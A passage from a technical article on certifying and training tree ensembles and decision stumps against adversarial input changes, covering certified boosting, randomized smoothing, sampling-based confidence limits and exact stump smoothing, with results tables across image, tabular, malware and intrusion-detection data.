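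With *u* = 0.3 and *v* = −0.3, the attacker does the most damage by lowering the amount below 0.50, which gives a score of 0.2. With *u* = 0.8 and *v* = −0.8, raising the amount above 0.54 does more damage and gives a score of 0.1. The training loss accounts for this switch because the attacker moves last here.

The best leaf values are also easy to find. Each term inside the minimum in this formula is linear in *u* and *v*, so the minimum is concave. A convex, decreasing function such as exp(−*z*) turns a concave function into a convex one, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Any local minimum of the total loss over the training set is therefore a global minimum, and an algorithm that adjusts the two leaf parameters in turn will find the best pair.

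The algorithm tries thresholds just outside the attacker's reach from each training point. If neighbouring thresholds give the same loss, it takes the middle of the range. With *n* training points and T stumps, finding the best new stump on one feature takes O(*n*² T log T) time. The algorithm also caps leaf values at about 1, because a leaf that only one class can reach would otherwise get an infinite value. Andriushchenko and Hein found that the cap also improved the models.

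### Boosted trees

Computing the exact worst case is NP-hard for deeper trees, so for these the method minimises the tree-by-tree bound. Let G be the sum of the worst leaf values, multiplied by *y*, that an attacker can reach in each existing tree. For a new tree *f*:

worst-case loss ≤ exp(−G) × exp(−(min over changes of *yf*))

The first factor doesn't depend on the new tree, so it works as a weight on the training example. Ordinary boosting uses the weight exp(−*yF*) instead. A payment with *yF* = 1.5 and G = −0.5 would get a weight of 0.22 in ordinary boosting, but it gets 1.65 here because the existing trees leave it without a certificate.

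The algorithm grows the new tree one split at a time. At each node, it considers every training example that an allowed change could send there, so an example near a threshold goes down both branches. Fitting the two leaf values is again a convex problem.

A split that reduces the loss at one node can raise the loss of the whole tree, since the same example may also reach leaves in other branches. TREANT avoids a similar problem by constraining later splits. Andriushchenko and Hein instead prune the finished tree from the leaves upwards, checking the bound on the whole ensemble's training loss. In the extreme case only the root split remains, which cannot raise the bound because leaf values of zero would leave the loss unchanged. The bound therefore never rises from one tree to the next. This remains true when the algorithm scales down each new tree's output, again because the loss is convex.

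Training time grows with *n*², compared with *n* log *n* for XGBoost. Certification with the tree-by-tree bound is much faster. It took 4.6 seconds on the ten-class MNIST test set, while the solver took 5.5 days to find the exact robust error. Andriushchenko and Hein had already made the solver about a hundred times faster on average by checking only whether any attack within the budget existed, instead of finding the smallest attack on each image.

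### Results on eight tasks

The table compares depth-4 boosted trees trained with the ordinary method, with the robust splitting of Chen and colleagues, and with certified training. The robust errors are exact.

| Task and ℓ∞ budget | Error, ordinary | Error, robust splitting | Error, certified | Robust error, robust splitting | Robust error, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 13.1% | 6.6% |
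| Diabetes, 0.05 | 22.7% | 22.1% | 27.3% | 40.3% | 35.7% |
| cod-rna, 0.025 | 3.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% | 24.2% | 21.3% |
| MNIST 1s and 5s, 0.3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| MNIST 2s and 6s, 0.3 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 6.9% | 3.8% |
| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 1.7% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Signs: 100 limit and roadworks, 8/255 | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Signs: 30 and 70 limits, 8/255 | 14.2% | 11.5% | 13.8% | 28.8% | 20.9% |

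Certified training gave the lowest robust error on every task, lower than that of the adversarially trained models from the same experiment. On several tasks its robust error was about half that of robust splitting, although on breast cancer the drop was only from 18 vulnerable test cases to nine.

Certified training lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on diabetes, 3.5 on cod-rna and less than two on the other tasks. Compared with robust splitting, its ordinary error was higher on five tasks and lower on two. Andriushchenko and Hein also varied the budget on three data sets and found that larger budgets consistently reduced accuracy, except that some budgets slightly improved it on the shoes data set.

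On the diabetes dataset, the certified trees did no better than always predicting the majority class, which would give a robust error of about 35%. The comparison with robust splitting also doesn't isolate the effect of the certificate, because the two methods use different loss functions and only one caps its leaf values.

Certified stumps beat robustly split stumps on all of the eight tasks except diabetes. On the 2s and 6s, their robust error was 9.2%, compared with 13.9% for robust splitting and 99.9% for ordinary stumps. Trees did better still on most tasks, but greater depth did not always help. Their robust error fell from 4.8% at depth 2 to 3.0% at depth 8 on the 2s and 6s, but rose from 4.7% at depth 4 to 10.6% at depth 8 on the roadworks signs.

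### Why the bound becomes nearly exact

For the ordinary trees on the 2s and 6s, the exact robust error was 89.6% and the tree-by-tree bound was 100%. After certified training, they were 3.8% and 4.1%. Across all eight tasks, the certified trees' bound was within half a percentage point of the exact error. On three tasks, the bound equalled the error that a random-search attack found, so it must be the exact robust error, and no solver is needed to confirm it.

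The training loss penalises conflicts between trees just as it penalises real vulnerabilities, so training favours trees that have few of them.

The trees' thresholds may explain how this happens on the digits. In Andriushchenko and Hein's histograms, almost all the thresholds of the certified trees lie between 0.3 and 0.7, well away from the values near 0 and 1 that the other models use. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can brighten a black pixel only to 0.3 or darken a white one only to 0.7, so thresholds between those values are out of reach for most pixels. If an attacker can't reach any of the thresholds on an input's path through a tree, that tree's output is fixed and can't conflict with another tree's output.

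The same pattern appears on the traffic signs, where the budget is about 0.031 and the certified trees often split between 0.031 and 0.969. All the models for the roadworks signs relied on a few pixels, and Andriushchenko and Hein expect that shifting the picture by several pixels would ruin their performance. An ℓ∞ certificate doesn't cover such a shift, because it only covers small changes in the brightness of each pixel.

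With ten classes, the bound was looser. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the exact robust error was 12.5% and the bound was 15.8%. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.1, they were 23.2% and 25.9%. The method trains a separate ensemble for each class, each against its own attacker, but certifying an image requires comparing the true class's ensemble with every other ensemble. Training does nothing to prevent conflicts between ensembles, which probably explains much of the gap. These trees were also much deeper, at up to 30 levels.

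### The comparison with neural networks

In 2019, these tree ensembles were competitive with certified neural networks. On MNIST, the trees' robust error was 12.5%, lower than the bounds for two of the three certified networks in the comparison (26.9% and 19.3%) but higher than the best network's bound of 8.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, the trees' robust error was 23.2%, lower than both networks' bounds (30.7% and 34.5%). On CIFAR-10, the trees' robust error was 74.7% with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the best network's bound was 68.0%.

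The comparison slightly favours the trees, because their figures are exact while the networks' are upper bounds. An attack on the network with the 19.3% bound found errors on only 8.0% of images, so that network may have been more robust than the trees. Andriushchenko and Hein saw the close results mainly as a sign of how much certified training restricted the networks at large budgets, since the trees based their decisions on individual pixel values.

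Networks have since improved, but Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos find in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) that recent advances are smaller than earlier papers suggested. They also find that certified networks are still generally far less accurate than ordinary ones on unchanged inputs.

### A faster method that counts errors

The main drawback of Andriushchenko and Hein's method is that training time grows with the square of *n*, the number of training points. *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting* (Guo, Teng and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to *n* log *n* by replacing the exponential loss with the worst-case 0-1 loss, which is the number of training points that can reach a leaf with the wrong label. ROCT minimises the same loss, but the 2022 algorithm, unlike ROCT, chooses one split at a time, taking the rest of the tree into account.

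It does so by recording how many wrong leaves each training point can already reach. Suppose the algorithm is labelling a leaf that five points of class 1 and four of class 0 can reach. Considered alone, the leaf is better labelled 1, which gives four errors instead of five. But if three of the class 1 points can already reach a wrong leaf elsewhere, they count as errors whichever label this leaf gets. Labelling it 0 then adds only two errors, while labelling it 1 adds four.

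To split a leaf, the algorithm goes through the candidate thresholds in order, updating a few running counts at each one and using them to compare the four ways of labelling the two new leaves. This takes constant time per threshold, so sorting the thresholds takes most of the time. The algorithm makes a split only if it reduces the total number of errors, so the robust error on the training data falls with every split. By contrast, Guo and colleagues found that this error sometimes rose during training with GROOT and with the robust splitting of Chen and colleagues.

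They also proved that choosing splits by Gini impurity after an attack, as GROOT does, minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case squared loss. Minimising Gini impurity is equivalent to minimising squared loss when there is no attacker, but not when an attacker can respond to the leaf values.

For ensembles, Guo and colleagues adapted AdaBoost, an early boosting method in which each tree casts a weighted vote. They use the same tree-by-tree bound as Andriushchenko and Hein, with their own trees as the building blocks. If tree *t* has a weighted worst-case error of *e*ₜ on the training data, the ensemble satisfies:

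robust training error ≤ exp(−2 × sum over trees of (½ − *e*ₜ)²)

If every tree had a worst-case error of 40%, the bound would be 13.5% after 100 trees and 0.25% after 300. But trees this accurate may not exist for real data. If two training points of opposite classes differ by no more than 2ε in every feature, an attacker can move both to the same place, and no classifier can get both right under attack. The robust training error then can't reach zero, so later trees must get closer to random guessing.

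Guo and colleagues tested the methods on 18 two-class data sets, using repeated cross-validation. They scaled features from −1 to 1, so their budget of 0.4 for MNIST corresponds to 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1. Average robust accuracy for single trees was 78.0% with their method, 75.0% with Andriushchenko and Hein's, 73.4% with ROCT and 72.3% with GROOT. The advantage over GROOT was negligible on several small tabular data sets but large on images. On one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, their method reached 68.8% and GROOT 48.5%. ROCT was limited to 30 minutes per tree and a depth of 4, so its result is weak evidence of how well optimal trees perform.

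Boosting narrowed the gap between the two certified methods. Guo and colleagues count nine wins, seven ties and two losses against Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees, but this includes three CIFAR-10 tasks on which the older method had not finished after 12 hours. On the other 15 data sets, average robust accuracy works out to 81.3% for the new method and 80.3% for the old one, though only the older method's trees had a depth limit. The new method's clearer advantage is speed, as it was about ten times faster. The published tables give only robust accuracy, so they do not show whether the two methods reduce ordinary accuracy by different amounts.

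### Certified training for other norms

Both methods assume an ℓ∞ attacker. In 2020, Wang and colleagues published the first certified training method for tree ensembles under other norms, which limit the combined change across features.

For stumps, they build on their approximate knapsack verification method. Before fitting a new stump on a feature, the algorithm tabulates, for each amount of budget, the lowest score the attacker can force through all the other features. It then considers every way of dividing the budget between that feature and the rest, once with the perturbed input below the new threshold and once with it above. The smaller of the two results is a lower bound on *yF*. The new leaf values again enter this bound only through the minimum of two linear expressions, so the convexity argument still holds.

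For trees, the algorithm tracks how much of the attacker's budget is left for each training example at each node. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 0.10 who moves an example 0.06 to cross the first threshold has 0.04 left for later thresholds. Under ℓ2, 0.08 would remain, because the squares of the changes add up. The algorithm uses the tree-by-tree bound to account for the earlier trees.

Wang and colleagues found it important to start with a small budget and increase it during training. If training starts with the full budget, the first few stumps give the attacker too much room, and later ones can't easily use the way features share the budget.

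The table shows some of their results for stumps under ℓ1 attacks, with robust errors from a MILP. The ℓ∞ models come from Andriushchenko and Hein's method.

| Task and ℓ1 budget | Error, ordinary | Error, ℓ∞ training | Error, ℓ1 training | Robust error, ordinary | Robust error, ℓ∞ training | Robust error, ℓ1 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 1.0 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 95.6% | 99.3% | 35.8% |
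| Sandals and sneakers, 0.5 | 5.1% | 9.3% | 12.4% | 87.5% | 57.1% | 32.2% |
| MNIST 1s and 5s, 1.0 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 66.0% | 17.5% | 16.2% |
| MNIST 2s and 6s, 0.3 | 3.2% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 92.5% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| MNIST 2s and 6s, 1.0 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 99.5% | 44.2% | 33.5% |

On the 2s and 6s with a budget of 0.3, ℓ∞ training did almost as well as ℓ1 training, because the ℓ∞ models were also trained for a budget of 0.3 and an ℓ1 attacker with that budget can't move any pixel by more than 0.3. A budget of 1.0, however, lets the attacker set any single feature to any value. The ℓ∞ model for breast cancer failed almost completely against such an attacker, while ℓ1 training brought the robust error down to 35.8%.

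Ordinary error rose most on the images, by four to seven percentage points at the larger budgets. Training for ℓ1 also reduced ℓ∞ robustness somewhat. On the 2s and 6s, the model trained for an ℓ1 budget of 1.0 had a robust error of 15.3% against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, compared with 8.7% for the model trained for ℓ∞.

Results under ℓ2 were mixed. With a budget of 0.8, ℓ2 training lowered the stumps' certified error on the 1s and 5s from 66.5% to 36.6%. On the 2s and 6s, certified error fell only from 85.5% to 77.0%, and ordinary error rose from 3.9% to 13.7%. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) later used Wang and colleagues' stumps as a baseline for a method based on random noise.

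### Is an upper bound the better target?

Andriushchenko and Hein's case for minimising an upper bound depends on the bound being tight, because minimising a loose bound can select the less robust model. For example, if model A has a true worst-case loss of 0.3 and an upper bound of 0.9, while model B has a true loss of 0.5 and an upper bound of 0.6, training on the bound would select B, although A is more robust. This could not happen if both bounds were within 0.1 of the true loss.

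For boosted trees under ℓ∞, the bound is tight enough after training for certified training to work, but some of its advantage over adversarial training may come from letting the attacker respond to each new tree. Adversarial training instead chooses the tree's splits and leaf values using attacked copies that stay fixed. Weak attacks are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the adversarially trained model's robust error of 15.1% on the 2s and 6s, because the random-search attack found every error in that model that the solver did.

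In Wang and colleagues' results, trees were usually more robust than stumps under ℓ∞. Under ℓ1, where the tree-by-tree bound is looser, stumps were more robust. On the shoes with a budget of 0.5, the robust error was 65.2% for trees and 32.2% for stumps. On breast cancer with a budget of 1.0, it was 47.1% for trees and 35.8% for stumps. The looser bound may explain the reversal, but these ensembles also had just five trees, and the shoe trees were trained on a subset of the images.

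Interval bounds record only the lowest and highest possible value at each point in a neural network, yet networks trained with them often have better certificates than networks trained with tighter bounds. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) examines why. One explanation is that the tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. A good training bound therefore has to be easy to minimise as well as tight. The tree methods have an advantage here, because fitting the leaf values of each split is a convex problem with only two unknowns.

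According to Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, the best recent methods for networks combine the loss on attacked examples with a loose interval bound. These methods no longer minimise a pure upper bound. The combination is not a guaranteed bound, so certifying the finished network takes a separate verifier, which often needs a lot of computation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes exact verification as a growing bottleneck for certifiably robust networks.

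## What does random noise certify when the classifier is a tree ensemble?

Randomised smoothing doesn't need the trees' thresholds and leaf values, which all the proofs so far have relied on. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The larger the majority, the further an attacker has to move the input to change that answer. Researchers developed the method for neural networks too large for any verifier to handle, but the argument applies unchanged to tree ensembles.

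### The smoothed classifier

The method starts from an ordinary trained model, the base classifier *f*. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use Gaussian noise, so each feature gets its own random amount from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the class that *f* is most likely to give:

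*g*(*x*) = the class *c* with the highest probability P(*f*(*x* + noise) = *c*)

The toy fraud detector, for example, predicts fraud if the distance is at least 0.80, or if the amount is at least 0.50 and the distance at least 0.30, so it labels the payment with amount 0.52 and distance 0.40 as fraud. With σ = 0.05, the noisy amount is at least 0.50 with probability 0.66, and the noisy distance is at least 0.30 with probability 0.98. Both happen with probability 0.64, so the smoothed detector also predicts fraud. With σ = 0.1, the probability of fraud falls to 0.49, and the smoothed detector labels the same payment legitimate.

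### Why the radius holds for any base classifier

Let *p* be the probability of the most likely class under the noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that if *p* is above ½, the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same under every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and about 2 for 0.977. For the toy payment with σ = 0.05, *p* is 0.64 and the radius is 0.018.

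An attacker who moves the input by δ also moves the centre of the noise by δ. The noisy copies before and after the attack come from the same region of the input space, only with different probabilities. Cohen and colleagues look for the base classifier that would lose the most votes, among all those with the given *p*. It is one that gives the original class wherever the move makes noisy copies relatively rarer, and another class wherever it makes them more common. With Gaussian noise, this worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. After the attack, it still gives the original class with probability

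Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹ and ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the change. This is above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(*p*), and every other base classifier with the same *p* does at least as well.

The proof does not depend on how *f* works, because it uses only the probability of each class under noise. That probability changes gradually as the input moves, even though a tree ensemble's output jumps at every threshold.

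No larger radius follows from *p* alone, because the real base classifier might be the worst-case one. A decision stump is such a worst case because its boundary is flat. An input 0.1 from the stump's threshold has a certified radius of exactly 0.1, whatever the noise level. Smoothing a single stump therefore leaves its predictions unchanged and certifies its true robustness. For ensembles with more complicated boundaries, the smoothed classifier can be more robust than its certificate shows.

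### Other noise for other norms

For ℓ1 attacks, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, give a certificate based on uniform noise, which adds to each feature a random amount between −λ and +λ. The ℓ1 radius is

R = 2λ(*p* − ½)

The noisy copies now fill a box with sides of length 2λ. Moving the input shifts the box, and the share of the old box left outside the new one is at most the ℓ1 size of the move divided by 2λ. At worst, the base classifier gives the original class everywhere in the part the box leaves and another class everywhere in the part it enters, so the probability *p* falls by at most that share. With λ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, no change with an ℓ1 size below 0.4 can alter the prediction. The radius can't exceed λ even if *p* is 1, because moving one feature by λ replaces half of the box.

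Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, studied which noise works best for each norm. With neural networks on CIFAR-10, uniform noise gave a certified accuracy of 59% at an ℓ1 radius of 1, compared with 39% for the Laplace noise used in earlier work.

Smoothing is much weaker against ℓ∞ attacks, which most of the tree defences are designed for. Uniform noise with λ = 0.5 gives an ℓ∞ radius below 0.001 on an image with 784 pixels, even if every noisy copy gets the same label. Gaussian noise has a similar problem, since an ℓ∞ budget of ε over *d* features permits an ℓ2 change of length ε√*d*. Covering the budget of 0.3 that Andriushchenko and Hein used for MNIST would take an ℓ2 radius of 8.4. Yang and colleagues prove that better noise can't solve this for certificates that use only the class probabilities under noise, because the ℓ∞ radius at which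 they can achieve useful accuracy shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*d*. The problem is much smaller for a table with 14 features than for an image.

### Estimating the probability by sampling

With two features, *p* takes a line of arithmetic. Exact computation is also possible for some larger models, but the general method is to estimate *p* by sampling. Cohen and colleagues do it in three steps:

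1. Run the base classifier on a few noisy copies of the input (100 in their experiments) and pick the most common class.
2. Run it on many fresh noisy copies (100,000) and count how often that class comes up.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for *p* from the count. If the limit is above ½, return the class and the radius, and otherwise abstain.

The second step has to use new noisy copies of the input, because reusing the copies from the first vote would make the estimate too high for a class that won by chance.

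Suppose 800 of 1,000 noisy copies agree. The estimate of *p* is 0.80, but the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.76. With σ = 0.25, using the limit instead of the estimate reduces the radius from 0.21 to about 0.17.

This guarantee is weaker than a verifier's because the procedure has up to a 0.1% chance of returning too large a radius for each input. Among 10,000 inputs, that could mean ten such errors on average. Taking more samples brings the limit closer to the true *p* but does not change the permitted error rate, which the user sets.

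Sampling also limits how large a radius can get. If the true probability is *p*, then *n* samples all agree with probability *p*ⁿ. After *n* unanimous samples, the lower limit is the value of *p* for which this equals the error rate α, which is α^(1/*n*). With 100,000 samples and an error rate of 0.1%:

0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8

Even a classifier that gives every input the same label, and so can't be fooled, gets a certified radius of only about 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues round this to 4σ, but reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 samples, and reaching 5σ about 24 million.

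A larger σ raises the maximum radius that smoothing can certify, but it also hides more of the input. On ImageNet, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced the smoothed networks' ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. Reaching the ℓ2 radius of 8.4 on MNIST would take a σ of at least 2.2, and because the pixels run only from 0 to 1, that much noise would leave little of the digit visible.

Ordinary predictions also need sampling, though far less of it. The procedure again abstains when the vote is close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which may bring the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain, even though the smoothed classifier's true answer has not changed. A smoothed fraud detector therefore needs a rule for handling payments on which it abstains.

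With more than two classes, a certificate can also use the probability of the runner-up:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p* of the top class) − Φ⁻¹(*p* of the runner-up))

If the top two classes have probabilities 0.45 and 0.10, the formula that uses both gives a radius of 0.58σ, whereas the simpler formula gives no certificate because the top class has less than half the votes. However, the two-probability formula needs confidence limits for several classes at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) show in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that earlier work divided the permitted error rate among the classes incorrectly.

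Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in 2019. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the result of the vote, which replaces up to 10,000 runs of the base classifier with one. On images, certified accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the sampled version. However, the confidence level applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data, which excludes inputs that an attacker has already altered. Tree ensembles are usually much faster to run than large networks, so they need this shortcut less.

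### What the certificate covers

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original forest. Suppose a forest classifies payments correctly except in a band of amounts 0.001 wide, and an input lies just outside the band. With σ = 0.1, at most 0.4% of the noisy copies land in the band, so *p* is at least 0.996 and the radius is about 0.27. An attacker can still fool the original forest by changing the amount by about 0.001, so a company that certifies the smoothed version but runs the original has no guarantee.

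The certificate also holds only in the norm that matches the noise, and only for features that receive noise. If an attacker controls only some of the features, the defender can add noise to those alone, which gives a certificate for changes to them and leaves the other features intact. Rounding or clipping the noisy values, for instance to keep a packet count from going negative, doesn't invalidate the proof, because this step can be treated as part of the base classifier.

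### Why a forest's own randomness gives no certificate

A random forest uses randomness only during training, to resample the data (called bagging) and to choose which features are available at each split. The finished forest gives the same input the same votes every time, so random training and voting among trees do not make it a smoothed classifier.

Smoothing draws new noise around every input it classifies and takes a vote over the noisy copies. The proof relies on the overlap between the noise around the original input and the noise around the altered one, which means this vote can change only gradually. The votes of the trees in an ordinary forest can change all at once. If 100 trees all split the amount at 0.50, they may vote unanimously for fraud at 0.501 and unanimously against it at 0.499. The size of the trees' majority therefore gives no lower bound on the distance to a successful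 attack.

Bagging can certify robustness to altered training data. If each tree is trained on only a small random sample, a few tampered examples can affect only a few trees, too few to overturn a clear majority.

A forest can still serve as the base classifier, and averaging its trees may make it a good one. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, found that ensembles' predictions were more consistent under noise than those of single models. Combining 3 to 10 classifiers raised the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over the best member. But they tested image classifiers trained on noisy images. Ordinary tree ensembles are not trained on noisy data, and their trees often share thresholds, so noise that flips one tree's prediction may flip many others.

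### Smoothing in use on trees and malware detectors

In 2019, Lee and colleagues smoothed a single decision tree that predicted a biochemical property of molecules from 1,024 binary features. Because the features were binary, they flipped them at random instead of adding noise, which gives an ℓ0 certificate. Changing one feature was enough to push the ordinary tree's predicted probability all the way to the wrong extreme, and the smoothed tree was consistently more robust.

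The experiment also shows that the theorem gives a weaker guarantee because it applies to any classifier. Lee and colleagues compared this general certificate with an exact one that used the structure of the tree. The two guaranteed probabilities differed on average by 0.36 when the attacker could change one feature and by 0.40 when the attacker could change two. There may be no alternative to the general certificate for a very large neural network, but a tree's thresholds are easy to read, and sampling does not use them.

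Malware researchers have adapted smoothing to inputs for which Gaussian noise makes little sense. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes one method that replaces random bytes of a program and another that deletes them. The deletion method had a certified accuracy of 91% against attackers who edit up to 128 bytes, but many real attacks edit more. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) uses features extracted from Windows programs instead of raw bytes, removing some groups of features at random and adding noise to others. Tree-based detectors also use extracted features, so this kind of noise could in principle be used to smooth a forest, but the results for byte-level detectors don't show how well that would work.

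*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, July 2026) mainly studies language models that read network records as text, but it also uses sampling to smooth large boosted ensembles, built with XGBoost and LightGBM and trained without noise. Li used σ = 0.25 on scaled features, 200 samples per input and an error rate of 0.1%. One version adds noise only to the features an attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes, and the other adds it to every feature. The table gives certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05. For an input to be certified at that radius, about 138 of its 200 noisy copies must get the correct label.

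| Data set | Controllable features | XGBoost, noise on these | XGBoost, noise on all | LightGBM, noise on these | LightGBM, noise on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 53% | 73% | 37% | 17% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 67% | 73% | 80% | 87% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 74% | 3% | 67% | 18% |

XGBoost's best and worst results, 74% and 3%, come from the same trained model on the same data set. The only difference is that the 3% result also adds noise to the 56 features the attacker does not directly control. Li does not identify which features cause the drop. A likely cause is split thresholds very close to common values, which Andriushchenko and Hein found in ordinary models of MNIST digits. If a feature is nearly always 0 and a tree splits it at 0.001, noise with σ = 0.25 sends about half of the copies to the wrong side.

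On CIC-IDS-2018, by contrast, XGBoost did better with noise on every feature, even though that certificate covers more attacks. The gap is about 32 of the 160 test inputs, too large to attribute to chance. On HIKARI-2021 the gaps are only seven or eight inputs out of 120.

Li draws two conflicting conclusions from these results. The first is that tree ensembles trained without noise are "unstable under any input noise". The second is that trees tolerate noise better than language models do, so only language models need noise in their training. LightGBM's 87% on HIKARI-2021 contradicts the first conclusion. XGBoost's 3% counts against the second, as does LightGBM's 17% on CIC-IDS-2018, where always predicting the same one of the four classes would score 25%. Stability under noise seems to depend on the data, the model and the features that receive the noise.

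Li didn't train any trees on noisy data, so we can't tell from the experiment how much that would help. Training on noisy data raised one of the language models' certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 from 21% to 76%. There is reason to expect a gain for trees too, since the stumps in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* performed very poorly under noise when trained only on clean data.

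A radius of 0.05 is also small. It covers ℓ∞ changes of only 0.013 across the 14 controllable features of CIC-IDS-2018. Covering an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 would take a radius of 0.187, and Li gives results at that radius only for the language models. The 200 samples, chosen because language models are slow, limit the radius to about 1.8σ, or 0.46. XGBoost is fast enough to use many more samples, but they would mainly help inputs on which the vote was close.

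## When can the effect of the noise be computed exactly?

Sampling doesn't use a tree ensemble's thresholds and leaf values, although anyone with the model can read them. For decision stumps, *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) shows how to compute from these values the exact probability *p* that the ensemble predicts the right class under noise. This short calculation can replace the 100,000 noisy copies, and the usual formulas then turn *p* into a radius. The guarantee no longer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the classifier doesn't need to abstain when the vote is close.

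### Adding up the stumps one feature at a time

The noise is independent across features, so stumps on different features give independent outputs, but stumps on the same feature do not. Suppose two stumps split the amount of a payment at 0.50 and 0.54, the amount is 0.52, and σ is 0.05. The noisy amount is below 0.50 with probability 0.345 and above 0.54 with the same probability. Treating the stumps as independent would give a 12% chance that the noisy amount is both below 0.50 and above 0.54, which is impossible.

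Horváth and colleagues therefore merge all the stumps on one feature into a single step function, which they call a meta-stump. In this example it has three steps, with probabilities 0.345, 0.31 and 0.345. Andriushchenko and Hein grouped stumps in the same way for their ℓ∞ certificates, but they needed only the worst step the attacker could reach, whereas the calculation here weights every step by its probability.

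The ensemble's total is now a sum of independent random values, one per feature. With three steps on each of 784 pixels there would be 3^784 combinations, but only their totals matter, and many combinations can share a total. To make sure that they do, the method rounds every leaf value, which lies between 0 and 1, to a multiple of 0.01. An ensemble of M stumps then has at most 100M + 1 possible totals. The algorithm stores the probability of each total and updates the list one feature at a time:

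P(total is *t* after *i* features) = sum over steps of P(feature *i* lands on the step) × P(total is *t* minus the step's value after *i* − 1 features)

This is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by extending stored answers to smaller ones.

In this example, three stumps have equal votes, each uses a different feature, and the noise has σ = 0.5. The input lies 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 on the correct side of the three thresholds. The stumps therefore vote correctly under noise with probabilities 0.841, 0.841 and 0.691. The table shows how the distribution of the number of correct votes changes as each stump is added.

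| | 0 correct | 1 correct | 2 correct | 3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stump | 0.159 | 0.841 | | |
| After the second | 0.025 | 0.267 | 0.708 | |
| After the third | 0.008 | 0.100 | 0.403 | 0.489 |

The majority vote is correct when at least two stumps are correct, which happens with probability 0.403 + 0.489 = 0.892. The certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.892) = 0.62.

Rounding the leaf values changes the ensemble slightly, but it happens before the smoothing, so the calculation is exact for the rounded ensemble. In tests on the MNIST 1s and 5s, grids of 50 or more steps all gave similar results, but a grid of ten steps reduced accuracy under ℓ1 noise from about 95% to 73%. Certifying the whole test set of 2s and 6s, about 2,000 images, took about three seconds with more than 500 stumps.

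### Which classifier the radius describes

Without noise, an attacker can flip the vote of the three stumps by crossing the thresholds at distances 0.5 and 0.25. This change has length √(0.5² + 0.25²) = 0.56, which is less than the certified radius of 0.62. The certificate is still correct because it describes the smoothed vote. Just past those two thresholds, the first stump is still right with probability 0.841 and the other two with probability 0.5. The majority under noise is therefore right with probability 0.67, so the smoothed ensemble still predicts the correct class.

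The smoothed vote is more robust than its certificate guarantees. The nearest point at which its probability of being right falls to one half is about 0.72 away. Computing *p* exactly removes the sampling error but not this gap, which arises because the theorem allows for the worst possible base classifier.

### Training stumps for the noise

Stumps trained without noise can perform very badly when smoothed. Horváth and colleagues trained an ensemble of stumps on clean breast cancer data, with features scaled from 0 to 1, and smoothed it with σ = 1. Its accuracy fell to 26.3%, and its certified accuracy was 25.5% at every radius they report from 0.25 to 0.75. The smoothed model apparently gave nearly every patient the label of the rarer class. When the noise is as large as a feature's whole range, the mix of classes on each side of a threshold is very different from the mix used to fit the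 leaf values.

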